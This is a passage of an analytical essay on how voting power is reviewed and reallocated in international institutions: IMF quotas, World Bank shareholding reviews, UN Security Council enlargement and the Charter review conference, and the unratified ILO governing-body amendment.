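In October 2026 the United States held that the IMF had enough money. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said that future reviews should be based on whether the Fund needs more resources, and that any realignment should use a new formula and reflect members' positions in the world economy (*Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions*, 2026).

There is a reasonable case for starting with resources. Quotas are primarily financial commitments backed by taxpayers, and the IMF should not raise capital it does not need just to redistribute votes. Bessent could also cite the Diriyah principles, which list the adequacy of resources before the distribution of shares.

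Quota shares change only when quotas increase. If the Fund has sufficient resources, the review ends without an increase, as the fifteenth did, and shares stay as they are. A government that wants to preserve its share can therefore argue that the IMF already has enough money, without opposing realignment itself. Members have made this argument easier by lending to the Fund whenever it ran short.

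The emerging economies reply that the distribution of votes is a problem in its own right. In April 2026 the G24 (2026) called for "timely and meaningful progress" on the seventeenth review, and two years earlier it had said that under-representation undermines the Fund's legitimacy and credibility. In a renewed call for reform, China said that emerging and developing countries have 60 per cent of world GDP but only 40 per cent of the votes (Caixin Global, 2025).

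The 60 per cent is a PPP figure. At market exchange rates the same group has about 43 per cent of world GDP, close to its share of the votes. How under-represented the group is as a whole therefore depends mostly on which exchange rate one thinks appropriate. Tran questions PPP because countries trade and lend to each other at market rates. Defenders of PPP answer that market rates fluctuate in crises and undervalue what poorer countries produce. China is badly under-represented on either measure, but most of the group's other members are not obviously under-represented.

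This weakens the coalition for reform. African and Latin American governments support realignment in principle, but under the present formula sub-Saharan Africa would lose 0.8 points and Latin America and the Caribbean would lose 1.5. An increase in basic votes would be better for them but would reduce China's share. Colodenco and colleagues propose raising the weight of GDP to 85 per cent, counting more of it at PPP, strengthening the compression factor, increasing basic votes and adding board seats for underserved regions. A package like this might hold the coalition together, but it would still need American votes.

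A new formula could suit the United States as well. The country has about 21 per cent of world GDP on the blended measure and 24 per cent at market rates, so greater weight on GDP would raise its calculated share. Tran expects Americans to press for a measure that also counts capital markets. Each side therefore wants a different new formula. Tran doubts that governments that distrust each other can agree on one, and expects them to build up their own defences instead.

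Emerging and developing countries have already built many alternatives to IMF lending. They hold more than $7.5 trillion in foreign reserves, and ten Asian governments run a $240 billion reserve pool with China, Japan and Korea. China's central bank has agreed to swap currencies with more than forty others, for a total of over $550 billion. These arrangements give China another way to gain influence over countries in financial trouble without an IMF vote, but they do little for the small borrowers that depend on the IMF.

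## World Bank shareholding reviews

In 2010 the World Bank's members agreed to review their shares every five years, which was less than the IMF's Executive Board promised. They have kept that promise, with reviews in 2015, 2020 and 2025, but voting power changed only after the 2015 review.

The reviews cover shares in the International Bank for Reconstruction and Development, the Bank's main lending arm. Each share carries one vote, on top of each member's basic votes, so a country can raise its percentage of the vote only by buying shares that others do not buy.

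### The promise of 2010

In September 2009 the G20 leaders asked for a shift of at least three percentage points of the Bank's votes to poorer countries. In April 2010 the governors agreed on 3.13 points, which would give "developing and transition countries" 47.19 per cent. The World Bank (2010) put the total shift since 2008 at 4.59 points, including an earlier increase in basic votes.

The governors also promised a review every five years, starting in 2015, that would consider members' weight in the world economy, their contributions to the Bank's mission, and progress towards "equitable voting power between developed and developing members". This is a pure review clause, because a realignment would "not necessarily be required with each review", according to the text quoted in the World Bank's *2015 Shareholding Review* (2015).

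Nobody defined "equitable", though developing countries agreed among themselves that it meant half the votes for themselves. The Board did not endorse this, according to Global Policy's *World Bank governance reform. "Puppet on a string"?* Under-represented middle-income countries such as China would gain more if each country's share followed the size of its own economy.

### Two counts of the same shift

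The World Bank's category of developing and transition countries includes South Korea and Singapore, which are rich and do not borrow from the Bank. In *Adjusting to multipolarity in the World Bank* (2011), the political economists Vestergaard and Wade tallied the votes again using the Bank's usual income groups.

| | Bank's count: developing and transition countries | Vestergaard and Wade's count: low- and middle-income countries |
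|---|---|---|
| Before 2008 | 42.60% | 34.67% |
| After the 2010 reform | 47.19% | 38.38% |
| Total shift | 4.59 points | 3.71 points |
| Shift agreed in 2010 alone | 3.13 points | 2.36 points |

South Korea gained 0.58 percentage points and Singapore 0.24, which explains nearly all of the difference between the two totals. The Bank defended its category by saying the IMF used the same one, but the recount better measures what the Bank's borrowers gained. Low-income countries gained least. Their share rose from 3.45 to 3.94 per cent in the first phase and fell to 3.84 in the second, although the governors had promised to protect the smallest poor members.

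Both counts also assume that every country bought the shares it was offered. By the middle of 2015 the Bank's own figure for developing and transition countries was only 45.06 per cent. Vestergaard and Wade, in *World Bank governance reforms benefit rich countries* (Bretton Woods Project, 2013), blame Japan, Germany, Britain, France and Canada for buying unallocated shares and so reversing their earlier restraint. Of these five, only Germany is on the Bank's list of countries that had agreed in 2010 to forgo some shares. In *How Western states keep the lead in the World Bank* (2025), Vestergaard and Wade attribute most of the shortfall to developing countries that did not buy their shares, often because their parliaments had not approved the money. These countries have little reason to hurry because a larger shareholding, unlike a larger IMF quota, does not entitle them to borrow more.

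### The Lima principles and the dynamic formula

The 2015 review ended with a set of principles, which the governors endorsed in Lima that October. Reviews would continue every five years, using an agreed formula, and would aim at "an equitable balance of voting power". Members could judge this balance between groups of countries or country by country, so the dispute over the word "equitable" stayed open. The principles also protect basic votes and the voting power of the smallest poor countries. The last principle links rights to responsibilities, and says that members should contribute according to their means and protect the Bank's AAA credit rating.

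The governors adopted the formula on schedule in 2016. It combines the size of a country's economy with its gifts to the International Development Association (IDA), the Bank's fund for the poorest countries:

$$\text{calculated share} = (0.80\,E + 0.20\,D)^{0.95}$$

$E$ is the country's percentage of world GDP, averaged over five years and measured with the IMF formula's blend of exchange rates. $D$ is its percentage of contributions to IDA, with 80 per cent of the weight on the three latest rounds of fundraising. The exponent is the IMF's compression factor. Borrowing countries wanted the interest they pay on their loans to count as a contribution too, but most shareholders refused.

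Unlike the ESM's formula, which binds its members, the World Bank's dynamic formula does not change voting power automatically. The Bank's *Dynamic Formula* (2016) describes the formula's results as a starting point for negotiation. To turn them into votes, governors with 75 per cent of the voting power must agree to issue new shares, under-represented countries must pay for them, and other members must let their own percentages fall.

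The World Bank's *2020 Shareholding Review* (2021) lists every member's actual and calculated shares. These are percentages of shares, so the voting percentages differ slightly.

| Member or group | Actual share | Calculated share | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 6.01% | 12.05% | −6.04 |
| United Kingdom | 3.91% | 5.65% | −1.73 |
| United States | 16.77% | 18.25% | −1.48 |
| Japan | 7.20% | 6.93% | +0.27 |
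| France | 3.91% | 3.74% | +0.17 |
| Saudi Arabia | 2.77% | 1.12% | +1.65 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 4.53% | 2.49% | +2.04 |
| All developing and transition countries | 45.17% | 42.70% | +2.47 |

China holds half its calculated share. To close the gap by selling new shares to China alone, the Bank would have to issue about 6.9 shares for every 100 that now exist, giving China 12.9 out of every 106.9, or 12.05 per cent. That comes to roughly 190,000 shares on the Bank's present capital and would more than double China's holding.

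A correction aimed at China would cut the American shareholding from 16.77 to 15.69 per cent and the American share of the votes from 15.87 to about 14.85 per cent. Amending the Bank's articles takes 85 per cent of the votes, so the United States would lose its veto over amendments. If the members applied the formula to everyone, however, the United States would gain votes, unlike at the IMF.

### The right to keep one's percentage

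The Bank's articles also protect members through pre-emptive rights. Whenever the Bank increases its capital, each member may buy a part of the increase in proportion to the shares it already holds. No member has to buy, but one that does keeps its percentage.

In the four-member body from the first section, for example, A, B, C and D hold 40, 30, 16 and 14 shares, and the members want to shift ten percentage points from B to D. Nobody can take shares away from B, so they issue 50 new ones and ask B not to buy any.

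| Member | Shares now | Buys if B stands aside | Resulting share | Buys if B uses its right | Resulting share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 20 | 40% | 20 | 40% |
| B | 30 | 0 | 20% | 15 | 30% |
| C | 16 | 8 | 16% | 8 | 16% |
| D | 14 | 22 | 24% | 7 | 14% |

If B claims its 15 shares, all four members pay in more money and no voting power shifts between them. B can do this even if everyone else votes for the change.

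The right lets each member defend only its own share, so realignment does not need every member's agreement. If A were willing to buy less, D could still gain while B kept its 30 per cent. Vestergaard and Wade's 2011 conclusion that realignment needs the agreement of all the Bank's members therefore goes a little too far. But about three quarters of the members hold more than their calculated share, so closing the gaps would need consent from a great many of them.

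During the 2010 talks, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait stood to lose votes. According to Vestergaard and Wade, their leaders made clear to the Bank's president, Robert Zoellick, that they would block the reform if it cut their countries' voting power. The final deal let developing countries that stood to lose votes keep their voting power if they promised larger contributions to IDA.

### The 2018 capital increase

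The governors planned to decide on new shares by the autumn of 2017 but did so in April 2018. They raised the number of shares by more than a fifth, from about 2.28 million to 2.78 million. Slightly over half of the new shares went to selected countries, and members could buy the rest in proportion to their existing holdings.

The voting share of developing and transition countries was to rise from 46.9 to 47.4 per cent, only 0.21 points above what the governors had promised in 2010. China's share was to rise from 4.45 to 5.71 per cent. China would gain 1.26 points and the whole group only half a point, so the group's other members would together lose about three quarters of a point.

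Twenty-nine countries gained voting power, 68 kept the same voting power under special protection and 92 lost some. The 92 could have insisted on their pre-emptive rights, so members do sometimes consent to dilution. A rule that no country would lose more than 5 per cent of its existing share made it easier for them to consent. The capital increase in the same package probably helped too, as it gave the Bank $7.5 billion in new paid-in capital and a further $52.6 billion that it can call on if needed (World Bank 2018).

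The 2018 increase narrowed the gap between actual and calculated share for 32 of the 44 countries that were then under-represented, but the correction did not last. By the 2020 review, the gap had widened since 2018 for 30 of the 32, and for 28 it was larger than before the increase. Realigning shares about every eight years cannot keep up with economies that grow at very different speeds.

### Two reviews without new votes

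Members opposed to another change in 2020 had a fair point about timing, since countries had only just begun paying for the 2018 shares and the pandemic was taking up the Board's attention. According to the World Bank's *2020 Shareholding Review* (2020), others answered that the gaps would not close by themselves and that future boards would inherit a bigger problem.

Board members whose countries held 50.8 per cent of the votes preferred to close the review without any adjustment, and those with 21.7 per cent wanted to keep working on the options. Issuing new shares takes 75 per cent of the votes, but a simple majority could have distributed the 8,066 authorised shares that the Bank had not yet allocated to any country. The members who preferred to close the review did not want to use even these shares, which made up only 0.3 per cent of the capital.

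Timing was a weaker argument in 2025, because the Bank's staff and directors spent more than a year on the review and looked at 17 simulations, one of which raised basic votes from 5.55 to 8 per cent of the total. The Development Committee's *Report to Governors at the Spring Meetings on the 2025 Shareholding Review* (2026) states that, measured by the formula, 45 countries had too few shares and 144 too many. It also states that there was not enough support for new shares or for more basic votes, which would need an amendment of the articles.

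The members agreed instead on what the Bank calls "voice" measures. These include training for board officials, five more places on a secondment programme for officials from borrowing countries, and a working group on low-income countries, which have only 2 per cent of the votes. The ministers "acknowledged" the report (Development Committee, 2026). The Board put off the question of unallocated shares, and the next full review is due in 2030.

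Those leftover shares could matter more than they did in 2020. In September 2025 countries had not bought about 66,000 of the shares allocated to them in 2018, or 13 per cent, according to the Development Committee's *2025 Shareholding Review* (2025). Even if all of these had remained unsold at the final deadline in April 2026, and the Bank had offered them all to China, they would have covered only about a third of what China needs to reach its calculated share.

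### Should a bank's customers control it?

In July 2025 the Bretton Woods Project asked whether the shareholding review was "reform or ritual". Its *Development Committee ministerial statements analysis Spring Meetings 2026* (2026) called the outcome "extremely disappointing". Vestergaard and Wade had predicted that the review would probably end about where it started. Their worst case for 2025 was no realignment, no increase in basic votes and no new capital, which is what happened.

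They mainly blame the United States, which they say will accept at most a marginal gain for China, and Japan, which does not want China to overtake it as the second-largest shareholder. One interviewee said that Japan "would rather sink to the bottom of the sea". This account rests on anonymous interviews, because the Bank's reports do not name the countries that opposed new shares, but the distribution of votes makes it plausible. The United States and Japan together have 22.7 per cent of the votes, and with Germany, France or Britain they can block any issue of new shares.

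Rich shareholders argue that votes should reflect financial contributions. One director from a rich country asked Vestergaard and Wade, "Since when do the customers control a bank?" The Bank borrows cheaply on the bond markets because its members back it, and IDA relies largely on grants. The G7 countries and four other European donors pledged 80 per cent of the partner money in IDA's seventeenth fundraising round. New donors, including China and India, gave 2.5 per cent, up from 0.2 per cent four rounds earlier.

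This is a serious argument against giving borrowers half the votes regardless of what they pay in, but a poor one against selling shares to China, which would have to pay for them and so add to the capital behind the credit rating. Vestergaard and Wade propose requiring large shareholders to give to IDA in proportion to their shares. In return, no country's actual share could differ from its calculated share by more than 20 per cent. They would also abolish pre-emptive rights, but the Bank's articles require every member to accept that change, so any one country could stop it.

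Applying the formula more strictly would also hurt many of the countries that critics want to help. Sub-Saharan Africa already has nearly twice its calculated share, and developing countries as a group are over-represented by 2.5 points. Britain has the second-largest shortfall of any country, but in October 2025 it urged that the review should benefit low-income and vulnerable countries, according to a UK government policy paper. Increasing basic votes would help those countries more directly than the formula, but it requires 85 per cent of the votes, and therefore American consent.

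### A temporary seat on the Board

The Bank's articles let the five largest shareholders each appoint a director to the Board, while most other countries share a director with others. The 2010 reform moved China up to third place and left Britain and France tied for fifth. The Board let both countries appoint a director "solely as a temporary measure", until the first board election after 2015.

In August 2015, before the measure expired, the Board received a proposal to extend it. Ten years later, Vestergaard and Wade still list both countries among the six with their own director.

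Britain and France are also still tied, with exactly 3.913 per cent of the shares each, although the formula gives Britain a share almost two percentage points higher than France's. If the members applied the formula, the five largest shareholders would be the United States, China, Japan, Britain and Germany, and France would lose its claim to a seat.

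## The Security Council and the review conference promised in the UN Charter

Any of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can block a change to the Council's voting rules, even one that would leave its own vote untouched, whereas a World Bank member that uses its pre-emptive right protects only its own percentage.

The Council, which can impose sanctions and authorise the use of force, has fifteen members. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent members. The General Assembly, where all 193 member states have one vote each, elects the other ten for two years. Each Council member has one vote, and a proposal needs nine votes to pass. Except on procedural matters, any permanent member can defeat a proposal by voting against it.

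This veto is weighted voting in an extreme form. The results would be the same if each permanent member had seven votes, each elected member had one, and a proposal needed 39 of the 45. The five permanent members would have 35 votes and need four elected members to join them. If one of the five voted against, everyone else together would have 38. (The comparison ignores abstentions, which by long practice do not count as vetoes.)

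Any permanent member can also block an amendment that would remove its veto. Article 108 of the Charter, on the United Nations' *Chapter XVIII* page, requires an amendment to win the votes of two thirds of the Assembly's members and then be ratified by two thirds of all member states, "including all the permanent members of the Security Council". The United States would lose its veto in the IMF if its share of the votes fell below 15 per cent, but no economic decline could remove Britain's or France's veto in the Council, because the Charter gives it to them by name.

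### The offer of 1945

At the San Francisco conference that completed the Charter in 1945, Australia and many smaller states tried to narrow the veto. They failed because the great powers would not join without it, but they won the possibility of a later review. Under Article 109, a general conference to review the Charter can meet whenever two thirds of the Assembly's members and any seven members of the Council (nine since 1968) vote for one. The article's third paragraph provided that if no conference had been held before the Assembly's tenth annual session, in 1955, the proposal to call one would go on that session's agenda. It would then need only a simple majority of the Assembly and seven votes in the Council.

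No permanent member could veto the decision to call the conference, which made the veto easier to discuss. But any change the conference recommended would still need ratification by two thirds of the members, including all five permanent ones. The review clause was also weak because it required the General Assembly only to consider whether to hold a review.

### The vote of November 1955

The U.S. State Department's *Position Paper Prepared in the Bureau of International Organization Affairs*, a confidential brief for the US delegation to the tenth session, shows that Washington wanted the Assembly to decide in principle to hold a conference but leave the date open. It noted that no substantial number of states strongly demanded a conference, and that Britain and France were the most opposed outside the Soviet bloc.

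Some of the reasons were tactical. The United States did not want a conference in 1956, an election year, and could not predict what international relations would be like afterward. It had no firm position on what to change and hoped to avoid any debate about it. It also planned to find small and middle-sized states to sponsor the resolution. According to the brief, a review did have some value, because world opinion might induce the Soviet Union to ratify a few amendments, and even a review without results would show how far states were willing to go. But the other permanent members were not expected to accept the economic and colonial amendments that poorer countries wanted either.

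The resolution before the General Assembly on 21 November said that a conference to review the Charter "shall be held at an appropriate time". A committee would consider the date, place and procedures and report in 1957. The argument was mostly about "shall" (UN General Assembly, 1955). Syria wanted the committee to consider first whether a review was desirable at all. Sir Pierson Dixon, for Britain, opposed this because it would leave the question too open, but he reassured doubters that the committee could report in 1957 that the time had not yet come. Krishna Menon of India objected that the text bound later sessions to hold a conference while leaving them free to choose almost any date. He said an "appropriate" time could be in six months or in a hundred years. He would have voted for a text saying that a conference might be held.

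Prince Wan Waithayakon of Thailand gave a legal reason for deciding at once. A simple majority was enough only at the tenth session, so if the Assembly put the question off, a later session would need two thirds. The Assembly could use the lower threshold by deciding in principle to hold the conference, without committing to a date.

The sponsors did not need the lower threshold. The Assembly adopted resolution 992 (X) by 43 votes to 6, with 9 abstentions. The UN then had 60 members, so 40 votes would have met the ordinary two-thirds requirement. The Soviet Union, Ukraine, Byelorussia, Poland, Czechoslovakia and Syria voted against, while India, Afghanistan, Yugoslavia, Saudi Arabia, Yemen and four Nordic countries abstained. France had walked out of the session in a dispute over Algeria and did not vote. The Security Council approved the resolution in December.

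The Soviet delegate then announced that his country would take no part in the committee's work because it considered the existing Charter fully adequate. Any amendment would need Soviet ratification, so the committee had little prospect of producing one, even before its first meeting.

### The committee that was to fix the date

The Assembly extended the committee's life in 1957, 1959, 1961, 1962, 1963 and 1965. The 1965 extension required a report in 1967, and the committee met for two days that September. Its rapporteur was the Austrian diplomat Kurt Waldheim, later the UN's secretary-general. According to the UN General Assembly's *Report of the Committee on Arrangements for a Conference* (1967), he proposed a resolution to keep the committee "in being", with no new date for a report.

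Under this arrangement, any member state could ask the secretary-general to convene the committee. Canada asked whether a single request would be enough, and the chairman explained that the secretary-general would first consult the members and convene it only if that seemed desirable. The Soviet delegate repeated that there was no justification for a review. Nobody voted against the proposal, and seven members abstained.

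Until then, the committee had to report back, even if only to say that it had no date to recommend. The new text removed that duty, and the committee does not seem to have met again. No review conference has ever taken place, but the Assembly does not seem to have repealed its 1955 decision to hold one, so a government could still argue that the UN is obliged to do so.

Discussion of Charter review continued outside the promised conference. Colombia put suggestions for reviewing the Charter on the General Assembly's agenda in 1969, according to the United Nations' *Sixth Committee (Legal)* page, and a special committee on the Charter was still reporting to the Assembly forty years later. The preparations for 1955 also produced the Repertory of Practice, a legal study of how UN bodies have applied each article. The United Nations began it to help the Assembly decide about the conference and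 has maintained it as a reference work.

Article 109 still bears a trace of the episode. When the Security Council grew, the Assembly had to raise the number of Council votes needed to call a conference. The amendment, reproduced in United Nations (1968), changes "seven" to "nine" only in the first paragraph. The third paragraph, which applies to a session that ended in 1955, still requires seven votes.

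### Four more seats in 1965

The only change to the Council's membership came through Article 108, without a conference. Between 1945 and 1965 the UN grew from 51 to 114 members, and the number of African and Asian members rose from 13 to 61. The Council still had eleven seats, six of them elected. Latin American states and Spain had proposed an enlargement in 1956, partly to protect their own seats from the newcomers, but the Soviet Union tied enlargement to the dispute over China's seat, which the government in Taiwan then held.

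By December 1963 the African and Asian states had enough votes to force a decision on enlarging the Security Council. Their draft added four elected seats, raised the required majority from seven votes to nine, and reserved five of the ten elected seats for Africa and Asia. Shortly before the vote, the Soviet delegate asked the UN General Assembly to postpone it. He argued that an amendment without the consent of the government in Beijing would be illegal, and that Beijing preferred to redistribute the existing seats. Albania, which often spoke for Beijing at the UN, accused him of distorting the Chinese position. France also asked for a delay, arguing that a decision without unanimous support would not bring enlargement any closer.

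The Ethiopian delegate replied that the African states had negotiated for more than six weeks and wanted at least to see how everyone voted. The Assembly adopted the amendment by 97 votes to 11, with 4 abstentions. Of the five permanent members, only the Chinese government in Taiwan voted for it.

| Permanent member | Vote on 17 December 1963 | Ratified |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | Against | 10 February 1965 |
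| United Kingdom | Abstained | 4 June 1965 |
| China (government in Taiwan) | For | 2 August 1965 |
| France | Against | 24 August 1965 |
| United States | Abstained | 31 August 1965 |

The ratification dates come from the United Nations' *Amendments to Articles 23, 27 and 61 of the Charter*. The Assembly had asked governments to ratify by 1 September 1965, and the American ratification brought the amendment into force one day earlier. Missing the deadline would have had no legal consequences. The process took twenty months, while amendments at the International Labour Organization and the International Atomic Energy Agency have waited decades for ratification.

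Schwelb (1965), *Amendments to Articles 23, 27 and 61 of the Charter*, cites the French parliamentary debate, in which the rapporteur said that more African and Asian members would restore the Council's prestige and so allow it to counterbalance an Assembly that had taken on too much. The Soviet Union never explained to the Americans why it had reversed its position. Beijing had removed one obstacle by announcing that it would not object to the amendment, and Moscow probably did not want to leave the new states' cause to its Chinese rival.

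According to Secretary of State Dean Rusk, the United States had abstained because the agreement on numbers came too late and too suddenly for proper study. His letter and President Johnson's message to senators are in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *United Nations Charter Amendments* (1965). Johnson stressed that the veto would stay as it was, and Rusk added that larger councils should relieve the pressure to redistribute existing seats. For a permanent member, four new seats were therefore a small concession that could satisfy a majority that might otherwise have asked for a larger one.

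By the Banzhaf index from the first section, the permanent members lost little voting power when the Council was enlarged in 1965. Before then, a decision needed all five permanent members and at least two of the six elected ones, and since then it has needed all five and at least four of the ten elected ones.

| | Eleven members | Fifteen members |
|---|---|---|
| Winning coalitions | 57 | 848 |
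| Influence of each permanent member | 18.1% | 16.7% |
| Influence of each elected member | 1.6% | 1.7% |
| Influence of all elected members together | 9.5% | 16.5% |

Each permanent member lost less than a tenth of its influence. On the Shapley–Shubik index the change is smaller, from 19.7 to 19.6 per cent. The elected members gained something as a group, because nine of them can now carry a procedural decision without any permanent member, which the original six could not do.

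Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the UN, told the senators that voting alignments would hardly change and that the United States would be no more likely to need its veto. Schwelb thought this was optimistic because it assumed that the United States, Britain and France would vote together, when France and the United States had just disagreed over the American intervention in the Dominican Republic. The United States cast its first veto in 1970, which gives his doubts some support, although by then it might have needed one even if the Council had not been enlarged.

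### Negotiations without a text

Since then, the UN has grown to 193 members, but the Council has stayed at fifteen. In 2008 the General Assembly decided to move its long-running discussion of reform into intergovernmental negotiations, which began in February 2009. The negotiations cover five topics: the categories of seat, the veto, regional representation, the Council's size and working methods, and its relations with the Assembly. They have no deadline and have not produced a draft that governments could amend line by line.

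In September 2024 the UN's members adopted the Pact for the Future, a broad declaration on international cooperation. They promised to enlarge the Council, to treat the injustice done to Africa as a priority, and to step up efforts to agree on the future of the veto, including limits on its use. They also encouraged the negotiators to work towards a "consolidated model" of reform. Like the IMF's Diriyah principles, these commitments have no dates attached.

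On 28 July 2026 the Assembly agreed by voice vote to continue the negotiations in its next session. IANS's *India decries UNSC reform held hostage by small group* (2026), a report from an Indian news agency, calls this an annual ritual. India's ambassador, P. Harish, compared the talks to a soul passing through births and deaths on its way to liberation, and said they had been through seventeen cycles with no liberation in sight. Japan, speaking for the Group of Four (Brazil, Germany, India and Japan, which support one another's claims to permanent seats), complained that the negotiators' working paper still failed to record that a majority of states want more permanent and more elected seats.

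China was content with the outcome. Xinhua's *China welcomes rollover of intergovernmental negotiations on Security Council reform* (2026) quotes China's envoy calling the talks "the only legitimate platform" and insisting on consensus. Global Times' *UN Security Council reform should address over-representation of developed countries* (2026) reports that at the Assembly's debate on 22 October, the Chinese ambassador also opposed a hasty consolidated model, negotiations on a text, fixed timelines and reform in stages. He said he wanted more seats for developing countries, especially African ones. China is also the only permanent member from Asia, and two of the four main candidates for new permanent seats, India and Japan, are its neighbours.

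The other obstacle to the talks is Uniting for Consensus, a group of about a dozen states that includes Italy, Pakistan, South Korea, Mexico and Argentina. According to IANS, it blocks any negotiating text that lacks consensus, although governments can hardly reach consensus without a text. Harish returned to this on 26 October in a debate about the veto, pointing out that the 2008 decision asks for the widest possible political acceptance, which is less than consensus (IANS, *India decries 'disguised, de facto veto' preventing UNSC reform advancing*, 2026).

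The group's members have an obvious interest in keeping their neighbours from gaining permanent seats. Italy does not want Germany to have one, and Pakistan does not want India to have one. But they also have a serious argument against adding permanent seats. A permanent member never has to seek election by the Assembly again, however it behaves, and new permanent seats would fix this decade's power relations in the Charter just as the founders fixed those of 1945. More elected seats would keep members accountable and give small and middle-sized states more turns on the Council. The case for consensus is that a reform that passes narrowly over strong objections might never get the ratifications it needs.

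The 1963 vote counts against that last point. The Assembly outvoted two permanent members, and both ratified the change within two years. But the vote concerned elected seats and did not affect the veto. The precedent therefore favours both calling a vote and the kind of enlargement that Uniting for Consensus wants.

### Vetoes to be decided later

Some proposals are meant to get past the dispute by settling part of it only temporarily. In July 2005 the Group of Four circulated a draft resolution for a Council of 25, with six new permanent members and four new elected ones. The new permanent members would have had the same responsibilities as the old ones, but they would not have used the veto until the Assembly's members had decided whether to extend it to them, in a review fifteen years after the reform took effect.

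This offer reverses the arrangement in the Nice protocol, where the favoured states kept their extra weight until a fixed date. The new permanent members would have had to wait for the veto, and the draft did not say that they would get it after fifteen years. If the review had ended in disagreement, they would have remained without it. If extending the veto had required another Charter amendment, any of the five existing permanent members could have blocked it. If the draft had passed in 2005 and governments had ratified it as quickly as the 1965 enlargement, the review would have fallen in 2022. Russia invaded Ukraine that February and vetoed a resolution condemning the invasion the next day, so a calm discussion of who else deserved a veto seems unlikely.

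A sunset clause on the waiting period would have helped the newcomers far more, because they would have gained the veto on a known date. It would also have been harder to obtain, because all five permanent members would have had to ratify the future vetoes at the outset. A promise to review the matter required them to give up almost nothing.

The draft never came to a vote. The African Union insisted that new permanent members should have the veto at once, for as long as anyone had it, and Africa had 53 of the UN's 191 members. The amendment needed 128 votes, so without African support the Group of Four would have had to win all but ten of the remaining 138 states. Uniting for Consensus alone had more than ten members.

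Longer elected terms are the other kind of halfway solution. At present a state cannot be re-elected immediately after its two-year term. In 2004 a panel appointed by the secretary-general, Kofi Annan, suggested eight seats with renewable four-year terms as one of two options, and proposed a review of the Council's membership in 2020. Uniting for Consensus has supported re-election too. A state would lose such a seat unless the other states voted to renew its term. In 2008 Britain and France proposed new seats with longer, renewable terms. These would have become permanent only if the members decided so after an initial phase.

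India rejects all such categories. In the October debate, Harish said that "second class" members, with longer terms or with permanent seats but no veto, would "further entrench the very inequity we are seeking to correct". India holds that every permanent member should have the veto as long as it exists. This stops short of a break with the 2005 draft, which India presented again for the Group of Four in 2024 in updated form, since a state can hold a veto in principle and agree not to use it for a time. But it suggests that India no longer sees the waiting period as much of a selling point.

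The conference promised in 1945 gives India good reason to distrust a promise of later review. States that gave way on the veto in return for a review got a vote in favour of holding one and a committee, but the review never took place. A state that accepted a permanent seat without a veto would also lose much of its bargaining power, because the other members could say that they had already dealt with its claim.

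Even so, a permanent seat without a veto would be worth more than Harish's phrase implies. In the same speech he complained that the Council's sanctions committees and public statements work by consensus, so any of the fifteen members can hold up a decision, usually without explaining why. He had in mind China's blocking of sanctions on several militants based in Pakistan. An elected member has this power for two years, but India would have it permanently, even if the Charter never gave it a veto.

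## The ILO and the IAEA: reforms adopted but not in force

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency that sets labour standards, agreed to reform its governing board in 1986. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes civil nuclear technology and checks that governments do not divert nuclear material to weapons, agreed to reform its board in 1999. Neither reform is in force. Under the UN Charter, one permanent member of the Security Council can block an amendment by not ratifying it. Blocking an ILO amendment this way takes six of ten privileged states, while the IAEA gives no state special power over amendments.

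### Ten seats without an election

The ILO's Governing Body runs the organisation between its annual conferences. It has 56 regular members, 28 from governments and 14 each from employers and workers, according to Asia Business Daily's *South Korea Elected as ILO Governing Body Member for a 3-Year Term*. Ten of the government seats go without election to the states "of chief industrial importance", currently Brazil, China, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The other governments compete for the remaining 18 government seats.

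Each regular member has one vote, so the ten have no extra weight in any single decision. Their advantage is that their seats are permanent. If the other 177 member states took equal turns in the 18 elected seats, each would serve one three-year term in about thirty years. Larger economies serve more often. South Korea joined in 1991 and won its sixth term in 2024, so by the end of that term it will have held a seat for about half of its membership. If the ten lost their guaranteed seats and had to stand for election, most could probably expect to serve at least as often as South Korea and would seldom be without a seat for long.

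On 24 June 1986, the ILO's conference adopted an amendment that would abolish the ten seats, according to *Statuut van de Internationale Arbeidsorganisatie* (1987) in the Dutch treaty gazette, Tractatenblad. The amendment would double the Governing Body to 112 members, 56 of them governments, all elected. If states took equal turns, each would sit for one term about every ten years.

Benin ratified the amendment that December, and Bahrain, Bangladesh, Barbados, Botswana and Burundi followed in 1987, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Instrument for the amendment of the Constitution of the International Labour Organisation*. By 12 June 2026 the amendment had 130 ratifications. It needs ratification by two thirds of the 187 members, or 125, so it has met that condition.

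The 125 ratifications that the ILO amendment needs must include five of the ten states with reserved seats, and of those ten only India and Italy have ratified. Of the 177 members without a reserved seat, 128 (72 per cent) have ratified. The amendment would enter into force if three of the other eight states with reserved seats ratified it.

An ILO text from the 1940s required ratification by five of the eight states then considered of chief industrial importance, so four of them could stop an amendment. Today six are needed to stop one, about 3 per cent of the membership. No single state can block a change, but this may have made states more comfortable with delay. Each of the eight that have not ratified can point out that its own ratification would not be enough.

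Governments with reserved seats can also keep them without voting against the amendment, by leaving it off their parliaments' agendas.

### What the other members have tried

In 2021 the conference passed a resolution on equality among member states and fair representation of all regions. It invited the Governing Body's chairperson to report every year on efforts to complete the ratification. The ILO's *Report of the Chairperson of the Governing Body for the period 2025–26* (2026) covers this in two short paragraphs. One recalls the invitation, and the other records that the Governing Body received an update and took note of it.

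In March 2025 and again a year later, the Governing Body also asked for a high-level event to promote ratification, and the ILO scheduled one for the conference of June 2026. The ILO's notice, *High-Level Event to promote the ratification of the 1986 Instrument of Amendment*, describes the amendment as a way to make the organisation's governance "fairer and more inclusive". The announced speakers were the Uruguayan labour minister, who presided over the conference, the ILO's director-general, the head of its archives unit and Bangladesh's ambassador in Geneva. None represented a government that holds a reserved seat. The event does not seem to have persuaded any of the eight that had not ratified, since the count of ratifications on 12 June still included only India and Italy from the ten.

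Revising the list of states of chief industrial importance may have better prospects, because the Governing Body decides the list itself and can change it without amending the constitution. At its session in March and April 2026, it decided to draw up a new list, asked for a proposal on a committee of experts, and planned to take the decision in November. The November session took place, and Xinhua's *Gilbert F. Houngbo re-elected as ILO Director-General* (2026) reports that it gave the director-general a second term, but no decision about the ten states seems to be public yet.

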